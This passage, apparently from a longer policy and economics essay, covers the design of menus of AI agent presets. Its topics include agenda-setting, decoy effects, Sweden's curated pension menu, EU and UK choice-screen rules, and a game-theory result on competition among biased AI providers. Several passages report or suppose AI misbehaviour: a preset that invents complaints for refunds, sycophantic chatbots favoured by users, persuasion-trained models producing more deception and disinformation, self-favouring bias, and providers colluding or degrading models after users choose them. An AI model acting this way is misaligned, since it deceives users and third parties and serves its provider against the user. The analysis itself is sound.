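An AI company often controls both the offer and the fallback, whereas in referendums the law sets the fallback. The company could make its basic agent worse to get users to accept a preset they would otherwise have refused. It may also know a lot about each user. A superintendent has to propose one budget for everybody, but a company could offer 0.7 to someone whose ideal is 0.4 and 0.5 to someone whose ideal is 0.3, leaving both no better off than with a fallback of 0.1. A personalised menu can therefore give the curator more power than a public one.

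Written instructions can also serve as a fallback. If users expect that writing their own would get them an agent at 0.35, the curator can't get them to accept one above 0.45, even if they never write any. This is a good reason to put a text box next to a menu, even for people who prefer presets. The text box helps less if people expect to write bad instructions, because the curator only has to offer something better than what they think they would get.

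Users also can't always tell where on the scale a preset lies. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know more about the status quo than about a new proposal and aren't sure what its author wants. Such voters can use endorsements from people they trust. A consumer organisation could give users similar guidance by testing presets and publishing the results.

### When a group has to agree

The order of options has an additional effect when several people choose together. Suppose three colleagues need one preset for their office's travel agent.

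| Colleague | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheapest | Balanced | Fastest |
| Ben | Balanced | Fastest | Cheapest |
| Cleo | Fastest | Cheapest | Balanced |

Suppose three people prefer Cheapest to Balanced, Balanced to Fastest, and Fastest to Cheapest, each by two votes to one. If they vote on two presets and then put the winner against the third, the preset that enters last always wins. Whoever writes the setup questions can therefore decide the outcome by ordering the votes, without removing any preset.

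Ana could prevent this by voting strategically. If the office starts with Cheapest against Balanced, she can see that Cheapest would win and then lose to Fastest, her least favorite. If she votes for Balanced instead, it wins and then beats Fastest. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, much of the theory holds that whoever sets the agenda has almost dictatorial power over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. But the paper shows that the agenda matters more, even with strategic voters, once it can take all the forms that parliaments commonly allow.

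*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported experiments suggesting that someone can control a group's decision through the agenda alone "within a range of circumstances", though it was not yet known how wide that range was.

### Options that nobody is meant to pick

Adding options can also steer people. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto published experiments in which students chose between products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described by two attributes. The researchers added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the products but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone picked the decoy, but the share of students choosing the product it resembled rose by about nine percentage points on average. Researchers call this the decoy effect or the attraction effect.

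For example, a menu might give Cheapest 9 out of 10 for savings and 3 for speed, and Fastest 3 for savings and 9 for speed. A curator who wanted to promote Cheapest could add Saver, with 8 for savings and 2 for speed. Nobody should want Saver, because Cheapest beats it on both scores. But adding it makes Cheapest look like the obvious winner of one comparison, while Fastest has no obvious win.

The effect may be much less useful to curators than it sounds. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that it may be confined to products described entirely in numbers, such as a toaster rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photo of a hotel room instead of a quality score. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect clearly succeeded.

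Huber, Payne and Puto replied that we shouldn't expect the effect when people already have strong preferences, don't notice that the decoy is worse, or find the decoy especially unpleasant or attractive. These exceptions are reasonable, but they narrow the conditions under which a decoy would work. A marketplace that rates presets with numbers or stars comes closer to meeting those conditions than one that lets users watch an agent at work.

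A curator can also add an extreme option to make another look moderate. In a 1992 paper, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported that people split evenly between two Minolta cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When a third camera was available for about $470, 57% chose the $240 model, a shift toward the middle option known as the compromise effect.

A curator who wants users to accept an autonomy of 0.7 could add a preset at 1.0. This makes 0.7 look like the sensible choice, when it would look bold if the only other option were 0.4. Unlike a decoy, the extreme preset may suit some users, so it's hard to show that the curator added it to influence everyone else.

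### Sweden's pension menu

Sweden has tried both an open menu of pension funds and a tightly curated one. Since 2000, workers have put 2.5% of their pensionable income into the "premium pension", an individual account that they can invest in funds of their choice. The first menu had more than 450 funds. Any company that met some basic conditions could list one, and the government ran a large advertising campaign urging people to choose for themselves. Money from people who didn't choose went into a state-run default fund.

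About two thirds of savers chose their own funds in the first round. In 2004, Henrik Cronqvist and Richard Thaler compared those funds with the default. The default fund charged 0.17% a year, while the chosen funds charged 0.77% on average. Over the first three years, which included a stock market crash, the default fund lost about 30% and the average chosen portfolio lost about 40%. The most popular chosen fund, a technology fund that had done extremely well before the launch, lost about 70%.

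Three years is too short to prove that the default was better, and a crash in technology shares was bound to hurt people who had just bought them. The fees were a more predictable disadvantage. Within a few years of the campaign, fewer than one in ten new savers picked their own funds.

The menu grew to more than 800 funds, and some of the companies on it were dishonest. The Swedish Pensions Agency removed funds run by Falcon Funds in 2016 and by Allra in 2017, and courts later convicted people behind both companies of financial crimes. Allra had recruited savers by telephone, and they may well have assumed that a fund on an official list was safe. Stricter entry requirements then cut the menu to roughly 500 funds.

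In 2022 Sweden went further and set up the Fund Selection Agency, which is gradually replacing all the funds on the platform (IPE, 2026), one category at a time. Fund managers submit tenders, and the agency decides which funds savers can choose. By 2026 it was preparing its 14th round, for healthcare and biotech funds. Chambers' legal guide *Investment Funds 2025* (2025) calls the system "one of a kind" and says it drastically limits what is on offer.

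Fees have fallen sharply. In one category, the Swedish Fund Selection Agency picked ten funds, five of them new to the platform, and the average annual fee fell from 0.339% to 0.197%, according to its *Procurement report* (2026). The fee for a group of index funds fell from 0.129% to 0.039%. But even a careful curator can remove the best option for some people. The agency acknowledges that some savers in the index fund group may pay more, because one of the old funds had charged nothing and its manager didn't submit a tender.

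The agency's director, Erik Fransson, expects average returns to rise by about half a percentage point a year once the agency has replaced every fund. In European Pensions' *Swedish premium pension overhaul lifts European index fund returns* (2026), he says that one year of results is not enough for firm conclusions. The agency also has a stake in the forecast, since higher returns would vindicate its work.

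Sweden has tried to limit the curator's power. By law, funds must be suitable, controllable, sustainable, cost-efficient and of high quality, and the platform as a whole must give savers freedom of choice. According to the Swedish Pensions Agency, the new agency that selects the funds is independent, and the government can't influence which ones it selects.

This is encouraging for curated menus of AI presets, but only up to a point. Nearly every saver wants lower fees and no fraud, so a single agency can improve the menu for almost everyone. Savers disagree more about values. The agency has also raised the minimum level of sustainability, which some savers will welcome and others won't care about or may even oppose. A curator of flight presets could similarly require every preset to give some weight to emissions. For a user who wants only the lowest price, that would restrict the menu without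 improving it.

### Limits that no preset may cross

Some restrictions exist to protect people other than the user. If an agent using a preset called "Best deal" invents complaints to get refunds, the airline pays, though it had no say in which preset the user picked. A menu that covered more of users' wishes would make this worse, because some users want an agent that lies for them.

AI developers publish rules partly for this reason. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the business that built the product, and then the user's. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Under the constitution, businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it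 does but can't turn it against the users it is serving.

The rule about businesses limits what curators can offer. Under a rule like this, a travel company could restrict users to three presets of its own, but it couldn't include one that secretly worked against the person who picked it. Without such a rule, users would have to detect such a preset themselves, which is hard when they see only the results.

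Limits like these apply to written instructions as well as presets. Someone who wants an agent to invent complaints can't get it to do so by writing a prompt, as long as the model follows its rules. A text box therefore lets users ask for things the menu leaves out, but only within the developer's limits.

The case against such limits is mostly about who sets them. Few people would object to a ban on helping with mass-casualty weapons. But a developer can also decide how its agents handle politics, religion or sex, where many people disagree and no one is clearly harmed. Swedish savers who dislike the sustainability minimum can at least vote for politicians who would change the law, but ChatGPT's billion weekly users can't vote on OpenAI's rules. Publishing the rules is still better than secrecy, because it lets people criticise them and choose another product.

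It seems possible to decide which limits to accept by asking who would be harmed without them. An airline needs protection from false complaints. It's harder to see who needs protection from a preset that ignores emissions on a legal flight, though someone worried about climate change might say everybody does. People who disagree about a limit will often disagree about what counts as harm, so this test can't settle every case.

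### Letting other organisations compose the menu

Social media companies have faced the same objection for years. Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel, who worked together in a Stanford group on the power of large platforms, compared that power to a loaded weapon lying on a table. According to Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*, they argue that the people within reach of the weapon today may never use it, but a democracy shouldn't rely on the good intentions of whoever sits at the table next.

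The group proposed middleware, a layer of competing companies between a platform and its users. Fukuyama (2021) explains in *The Future of Platform Power* that Facebook, Twitter and Google would hand over moderation of political content to these companies. Each user would choose which company filtered or ranked what they saw. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller gives the example of a family-friendly version of Facebook run by Disney, and argues that middleware could solve problems that breaking up the big companies probably wouldn't.

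For AI agents, middleware would mean presets that work with any company's model and come from outside organisations. A consumer group might publish a preset for frugal travellers, and an environmental charity might publish another. The developer would still set the outer limits but would no longer decide which values were available within them.

Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, Nathalie Maréchal, and Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan argued in different ways that middleware wouldn't curb toxic content on social media and might even increase it. People who liked conspiracy theories could choose a provider that supplied more of them. Fukuyama replied that neither governments nor companies have a legitimate right to suppress such speech, and called middleware "the most politically realistic way forward".

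The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the critics asked whether people would see less harmful material and Fukuyama asked who should have the power to decide. The critics' worry is in one respect more serious for agents, because agents act. An agent that sends false claims to airlines harms someone directly, whereas a feed full of false claims about airlines may mislead its reader. That is a reason to keep a set of limits that applies to every outside preset.

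Bluesky's open market for feeds also suggests that middleware would spread power less than its supporters hope, since three services hosted nearly all the feeds and few users had liked even one feed. If most people kept the developer's own preset, the developer would still have most of the power, though those who objected could switch to someone else's.

### What choice screens have achieved

Regulators have mostly tried making companies show their rivals' products, which is simpler than middleware. A choice screen is a menu that asks people to pick a product, such as a search engine, when they set up a phone. It removes the default but does not settle who decides which options appear.

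Google's first search engine choice screens for Android phones in Europe showed how much it matters who composes the menu. From 2020, Google held an auction in each country for the three places beside its own search engine. Such an auction favours the companies that earn the most from each user. A search engine that shows fewer adverts to protect privacy, or that gives its profits away, cannot afford to bid as much. Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, refused to take part. Google dropped the auction in 2021 and let eligible rivals appear for free.

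Even without an auction, choice screens haven't changed much in Europe. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the British regulator that choice screens alone have failed to alter the European market, with Google's share falling by less than 2%. In Russia, where Google had a strong local competitor in Yandex, it lost far more market share after a choice screen appeared in 2017.

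The European result could mean that most people prefer Google, or that they pick the only name they know. An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2025, suggests that both are true. When the researchers made American computer users choose a search engine, very few switched from Google to Microsoft's Bing. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third then chose to keep it, though most went back to Google.

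Trying an agent could matter even more than trying a search engine, because people can tell less about an agent from its name. Letting people test a preset for a week, then asking whether they want to keep it, might therefore improve fit more than offering a longer menu would.

### European and British rules in late 2026

The European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. In July 2026, the European Commission made two decisions under the Act that affect AI agents.

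On Android, Google's assistant, Gemini, can respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks inside other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. A decision of 16 July requires Google to open 11 such features to rivals free of charge, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Google has until 1 August 2027, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Phone makers can still preinstall apps and choose the defaults, and can sell that position.

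In the agenda-setter model, the decision improves the user's fallback. Someone who dislikes Gemini will be able to switch to an assistant that can do as much, so Google should have less room to offer them something they don't want. People who never install another assistant will notice little difference.

Google may also restrict five sensitive features, including control of other apps, to services that meet privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for restoring the discretion over access that an earlier draft had ruled out. The European Commission's safeguards are that the conditions must be objective, independent bodies will also certify applicants, and each assessment can take no more than four weeks. An agent that can operate a banking app could do real damage, so some screening seems justified, but Google has an obvious interest in making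 it slow.

The other decision, dated 23 July, found that Google Search ranks Google's own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. These services include flights, trains, hotels and shopping (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The Commission fined Google €460 million for this, part of a total of €890 million that also covered restrictions on app developers (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026). The finding doesn't extend to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results, according to Rijo (*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026).

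Since 17 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has required Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The authority's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also covers generative AI features in search.

The CMA also wants to put AI assistants on choice screens. Under a proposal of 23 September, people in the UK would choose a search service when they first used an Android phone or opened Google's Chrome browser, and would get a reminder every year. The CMA (2026) announced that assistants such as ChatGPT could appear if they met technical and security requirements. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that the screen would have up to 12 places and that users could try a rival for at least a week.

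The responses show that companies care about which options a menu includes. *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for broader eligibility, while the search engine DuckDuckGo warned that the proposed way of allocating places could favour large AI apps. Google has argued that the CMA's plans would cause decision fatigue and irritation, and has proposed fewer screens of its own design. Twelve options could overwhelm people, but this argument also serves Google's interests, because people use Google when they don't choose.

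The CMA expected to decide by the end of the year, and on 5 November it was still weighing the responses (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*). Its proposal and the Android decision both concern which company's assistant people use, and leave each company free to decide which presets to offer inside its own assistant.

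## Whether competition among providers protects the user

Regulators who want phones to offer several assistants expect companies to serve people better when people can easily switch. It isn't obvious that this works, because every company may put its own interests first. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can give a user nearly ideal service even if no provider shares the user's aims, as long as the providers' aims differ in a particular way.

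### Biases that cancel out

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults medical models from drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies and two equally common kinds of patient. The right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.5. Each company values the result as the doctor does, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its drug.

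| Better drug for the patient | Doctor prescribes | Value to the doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| B | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

Each company prefers its own drug for every patient. But one of them makes the sale whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the bias always puts the average of the two companies' values exactly 0.15 above the doctor's value.

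The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' values, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's values:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and U₁ to U_k are its values to the k providers. The weights can't be negative, and the inequality must hold for every action and every set of facts. In the medical example, both weights are 0.5, c is −0.15 and ε is zero. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the providers' values.

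This condition is weaker than good coverage, since only a weighted mixture of the providers' aims has to be close to the user's, and nobody needs to know the weights. Adding a provider can't make the condition harder to meet, because the new provider's weight can be zero.

The condition could also hold if every provider tried to match the user and missed in a random direction, since random errors tend to average out. But this may take many providers. With four possible actions and ten possible sets of facts, the paper's formula gives 369 as the number of independently developed models needed for 95% confidence that their plain average comes within 0.1. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights.

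### Why a rival has to offer good service

In the version of the game closest to a menu, all the providers first commit to how their models will converse, much as a company does when it releases a finished model. The user then evaluates every model and picks the one that would give the best results on average. A real case, such as a patient, comes up only after this choice. The user discusses it with only the chosen model and then acts. The user's action affects every provider, including those the user didn't pick. For example, company B still profits if company A's model recommends drug B.

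Suppose company A's model always recommends drug A. The doctor then gets 0.6 on average, company A gets 0.9 and company B gets 0.6. Company B can attract the doctor with a slightly more honest model, which recommends drug A to one in ten of the patients who need it and drug B to everyone else. The doctor now gets 0.61 and switches, and company B's result rises to 0.895. Company A can win the doctor back by recommending drug B to two in ten of the patients who need it. One of the companies always has a reason to go further until both models recommend the right drug every time. The doctor then gets 0.7 and each company gets 0.85.

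The proof covers any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no provider could do better by changing its own model alone, regardless of the sequence of moves that led there. Suppose the doctor were getting only 0.65 in equilibrium. The companies' average would then be 0.80. If either company switched to an honest model, the doctor would choose it, and the companies' average would rise to 0.85. At least one company would gain from that and would make the switch itself, so 0.65 can't be an equilibrium.

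When the weighted average matches the user's values only to within ε, it can be off by ε in the current situation and by ε again in the ideal one. The guarantee is therefore

user's value in any equilibrium ≥ value with a perfectly aligned provider − 2ε

### Consulting every agent before deciding

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who consults all the models before each decision. The same guarantee holds if a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best possible action, for instance by passing on everything it knows.

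Consulting several biased sources isn't enough if they ignore one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge values a correct verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecution wants convictions and the defence wants acquittals, and their values add up exactly to the judge's. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because a judge with no information will convict. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecution vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the most the judge will believe. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as by convicting everyone without a hearing, compared with 2 if the information were honest.

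The remaining result is for imperfectly rational users. These users tell the models honestly what they believe, and they usually but not always choose the action that looks best. If m(a) is how good action a looks, the chance of choosing it is

exp(λ × m(a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(λ × m) over all the actions)

A larger λ means a more reliable user. The average loss from this kind of inconsistency is at most ln(number of actions)/λ, or 0.028 for four flights and a λ of 50. It can be much smaller. With the four flights from the earlier example, this user would choose B about 68% of the time and D about 32%, and lose 0.005 on average.

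Such users still do nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium, but the result needs two further conditions. The user's knowledge must overlap with the models', so that learning one makes the other less useful, and the conversations must be long. With four actions and a 1% chance of failure, one of the error terms falls to 0.1 only after about 1.2 quadrillion rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds than this worst-case figure, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a chat of ordinary length.

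### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues simulated providers that all try to match a user's values but don't fully succeed. They wrote a prompt asking GPT-4.1 mini to judge actions by gut feeling, as an everyday person would, and had GPT-4.1 reword it in 100 ways. GPT-4.1 mini's scores for 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, using the original prompt, represented the user's values, and the 100 reworded prompts represented the providers. In a second test, real people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset represented the user's values, and 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like a typical viewer represented the providers.

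The table shows how much smaller the mean squared error was with the best weighted combination than with the best single provider.

| Test | Weights add up to 1 | Weights can add up to anything | Providers with any weight in the looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 52% smaller | 52% smaller | about 18 of 100 |
| MovieLens | 71% smaller | 75% smaller | about 26 of 100 |

Squared error makes the gains look larger than they are. A 52% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 31%, and a 71% cut reduces it by about 46%. The weights also mattered. On MovieLens, a plain average of the providers did worse than the best single provider. The results were similar when the prompts started from six distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst, or those of fans of six film genres.

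Another test used OpinionQA, which contains people's answers to opinion polls and the answers of nine language models. For samples of 50 people, the best combination of models matched a person's answers better than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

These tests only loosely support the condition. They measure the average error, while the proof needs a small error for every action and every set of facts. The ETHICS test also used the same model for the "user" and the providers, which must have made a good match easier.

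Collina and colleagues then simulated the game in which the user picks one agent, with up to six providers. In one simulated market, the user's values equal, to within rounding, a weighted average of five providers' values, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The closest single provider is off by up to 0.22, even with the most favourable constant. Across all the simulated markets, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most of them, adding a second provider already brought the user a clear gain.

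### Many users with different values

The original game has only one user. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users who want different things and finds that the outcome depends on whether providers can treat those users differently.

Suppose two providers know which of 20 boxes contains a prize, and two users don't. Each user gets 1 for opening the right box, nothing for opening a wrong one, and 0.1 for staying out, which is better than guessing. The first provider gains 1/3 if the first user finds the prize and 2/3 if the second user stays out. The second provider wants the reverse.

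If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there is an equilibrium in which neither provider's model reveals the right box. The users then stay out, and each provider gets 2/3. A provider whose model revealed the right box would reveal it to both users, and would get only 1/3.

If providers can personalise, the first provider tells only the first user and the second tells only the second user, because this adds 1/3 to each provider's payoff whatever the other does. Both users find the prize, and each provider gets 1/3. The providers would have been better off if both had stayed silent, but neither can gain by staying silent alone.

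More generally, the paper proves that with personalisation every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider. The result requires that each provider's payoff split into separate parts for separate users, and that a weighted sum of the different providers' parts for each user come close to that user's values. The perfectly aligned provider in this comparison has only the information that the providers share, so a company may still withhold information its rivals don't have.

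This seems to conflict with the finding that a curator who personalises a menu can leave each user no better off than with the fallback, but that curator has no rivals. When providers compete, one that offers a user a poor deal gives another a chance to offer that user a better one.

A single public model can also serve everyone well under a stronger condition, roughly that providers gain only when users gain. A provider could begin each conversation by asking what kind of user it is dealing with and respond accordingly, much like offering a menu inside one model. Users would have no reason to lie. But if a new user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, the provider may withhold information from everyone. With personalisation, existing users are still guaranteed to be served well.

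Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on the same polls, with groups such as liberals and conservatives as the users. The error for the stronger condition was about 30 to 40% larger than for the weaker one, and the theorem for public models multiplies that error. With one provider, the multiplier was about 14 for the best model and more than 20,000 for the worst, but adding one or two more models reduced it enormously. Among the political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

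### A bias that every provider shares

Competition can't remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose a user can choose between two travel agents, and both earn a commission from flight A's airline. The commission adds 0.2 to flight A's value for each agent. Both agents book A, which they value at 0.79, instead of B, which they value at 0.685. The user loses 0.095, and neither agent has any reason to offer something better. The closest match has an ε of 0.1, so the theorem guarantees the user only 0.485, which is less than the value of the worst flight on sale.

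Collina and colleagues' own film data contain a mild case. The average viewer rates *Star Wars* slightly above *The Matrix*, 0.85 against 0.84. Of the six groups of genre fans who act as providers, five prefer *The Matrix* and the science fiction fans rate the two equally, so no weighting of these groups puts *Star Wars* ahead.

Today's leading models share some biases. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. All three leaned towards individualism overall, most strongly for Nigeria, and Claude and GPT-5.4 did so almost equally. Competition among these three may therefore not give a Nigerian user who puts family duties first what they want. The models adjusted their answers when the prompt named a country, so users can probably correct part of this bias in their own instructions.

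Bias towards a provider's own company looks more like the drug example. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude models favoured Anthropic in two tests, while GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Many studies place most models on the political left, but *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) also cites work in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western ones favoured liberal democracy. A market with both Chinese and Western models would serve a wider range of users than one with only American models.

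Shared mistakes about facts are a separate problem, because the theory compares the user's results with those of a perfectly aligned model that has the same information, and that model could also be wrong. On one set of test questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Choosing models from different families may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), pairs of models from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as pairs from the same family.

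### Users who misjudge the agents

The selection game assumes that users know exactly how well each agent would serve them, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is demanding. The result for imperfectly rational users keeps this assumption. It allows for mistakes in choosing an action, but still assumes that users draw the right conclusions from the models' outputs.

Small mistakes about the agents themselves do limited damage. Suppose a user's estimate of each agent is off by at most e. The user will still choose a provider that offers ideal service unless some rival is within 2e of ideal. If a rival is that close, the user's pick can be at most another 2e worse. So the user loses no more than 4e or 2ε, whichever is larger. If estimates are accurate to within 0.02 and the providers' biases cancel exactly (ε = 0), the loss is at most 0.08.

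The larger danger is that people consistently overrate one kind of agent, which providers can then compete to offer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots and pick one to continue with. One affirmed whatever the user thought, one was neutral and one challenged the user. Most people (54.6%) picked the affirming one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The affirming chatbot may suit someone who wants comfort, but a user who wants to make good decisions could easily pick it by mistake.

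The pressure towards flattery may have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants disliked chatbots more sycophantic than the standard models and preferred newer models to older ones. These results are also consistent with companies having already found the amount of flattery people like best.

Competing for approval can also make models less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers and voters. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

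Users could check providers' claims against experience, but only for providers they have used. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a personal agent that compares offers from competing platforms, which can exaggerate how well an item suits the user. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match and the agent might as well choose at random.

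Keeping a record of past results helps, but it takes time. Suppose a user's agent chooses among 20 platforms that all claim to be perfect. The user's original platform is worth 0.5, another is worth 1, and the other 18 are worth nothing. Over the first ten choices, the user averages at most 0.15. The number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In tests on Amazon data, users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with one platform.

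### Collusion and changes after the choice

The proof covers only changes that one provider makes alone, so it doesn't rule out collusion. In the original medical example, the companies wouldn't gain overall from colluding. If both models always recommended drug A, company A would gain 0.05 compared with honest competition, which is too little to make up for company B's loss of 0.25.

The companies could do more harm by sharing their profits. Suppose that for some patients no treatment is worth 0.7 and either drug is worth 0.6. Each company would most like to sell its own drug but prefers no treatment to a sale by its rival, so competition leads both models to recommend no treatment. If the companies agree to split the 0.3 profit from every sale, either drug becomes worth 0.75 to each of them, more than the 0.7 from no treatment. Both models can then recommend a drug, and neither company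 has a reason to offer the doctor better advice.

A provider may also change its model once users have chosen it. If the doctor signs a long contract for company A's honest model, the company can raise its own result from 0.85 to 0.9 by going back to recommending drug A every time. Collina and colleagues reply that companies train models at great expense and then leave them fixed, so it is reasonable for now to assume that a company commits to its model. They accept that this assumption will become less realistic as agents change more over time.

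It is already doubtful that competition protects users of commercial products, because a company can change how a model behaves without training a new one, as OpenAI did when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. Users can leave if they notice a decline, but switching takes effort. If that effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.03, the doctor will tolerate a model that recommends the wrong drug to almost three in ten of the patients who need the rival company's drug.

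## Starting from a preset and adjusting it

A user who is unhappy with an agent can adjust it instead of switching to another company's agent. In the flight example, the Balanced preset gives each aim a weight of one third and books flight D. Changing the weights to (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) gives flight B a total of 0.683 and flight D 0.670, so the agent books B and the user's loss falls from 0.015 to zero. The new weights are close enough to the user's true weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the agent to book the right flight.

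The user can adjust the preset by hand. The agent can also work out what to change by asking the user questions, reading their past conversations or learning from their corrections.

### Editing a preset

Marketing researchers have studied preset editing with made-to-order products, where they call the ready-made version a starting solution.

Hildebrand, Häubl and Herrmann (2014), in *Product Customization via Starting Solutions*, ran nine studies, three in the field, on products such as shirts, cars, holidays and jewellery. They compared choosing every feature separately with picking a ready-made product and then refining it. People who started from a ready-made product found the task less complex, could imagine using the product more easily and were more satisfied with their choice. The benefits shrank when there were too many starting products. An earlier conference version (2013), which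 included a test with real customers on a car maker's website, also found that people who started this way were more certain of their preferences. This finding should matter for agents because many users have no settled preferences to write down, and a complete preset gives them something to react to.

These results are mostly about how people felt, not how well the product suited them. People who started from a ready-made product also bought more features and paid more. They may have discovered features they wanted, or kept some they would never have added themselves.

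Keeping too much of the starting product would be anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. Suppose the user from the flight example edits a preset by moving all three weights towards their true values, but stops short. The distance the weights have to move depends on the preset.

| Starting preset | Flight it books unedited | Loss if the user stops halfway | Share of the way needed to book B |
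|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | A | 0.095 | 56% |
| Balanced | D | 0.015 | 82% |
| Fastest | C | 0.155 | 54% |

A user who stops editing halfway gets the same flight as one who changes nothing, whichever preset they started from. Balanced needs the most editing to book flight B, but it is still the safest preset to start from because a failed edit does so little harm.

Which weight the user changes also matters. A user who lowers emissions to its true weight of 0.2 and splits the rest evenly gets flight B, but one who raises price to its true weight of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly still gets D. Unfortunately, a user who cares most about price will probably think of changing price first.

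The company can influence which parts people change. In field experiments for *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues varied the order in which customers chose the features of custom-made suits and cars. The order affected how often customers accepted the default, and therefore the design of the suits and the design and price of the cars. *Derivation of Starting Solutions Based on Product Architecture Flexibility Evaluation* points out that manufacturers can also save money by limiting complexity. The starting products may therefore suit the manufacturer as well as the customer.

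The curator still chooses the starting presets and decides which parts users can edit. A small menu like the ones PALM builds could supply the presets. Because the agent hasn't inferred anything about users, they can inspect and change everything if the text or weights are visible.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent can instead begin with a range of possible weights and narrow it with questions. It asks the user to compare two flights, drops the weights that don't fit the answer, and asks about another pair. Each time, it picks the comparison that divides the remaining weights most evenly, so either answer rules out many of them. It stops when no further answer could change the booking.

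Suppose the user has said only that price matters most, then time, then emissions. The agent can drop flight C immediately, because flight B has a higher total for every set of weights in that order. If all the weights in that order are equally likely, the questions go as follows.

| Round | Question | Share of remaining weights on each side | User's answer | Flights that could still be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
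| 1 | A or D? | A 55%, D 45% | D | B, D |
| 2 | B or D? | B 76%, D 24% | B | B |

The agent now books B. The user's weight on price could still be anything from about 0.39 to 0.59, but every weight in that range leads to B. With only four flights, the user could have compared them all without help. The method becomes useful when there are hundreds of flights, or when the agent can reuse the answers for later trips. For example, if B sells out, the agent can already rank D above A for this user.

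After one hasty answer, this simple version can permanently rule out the user's true weights. A more careful version only considers them less likely. A bigger limitation is that the agent can only ask about aims it already has, so it may never ask whether the user wants to avoid nights in airports.

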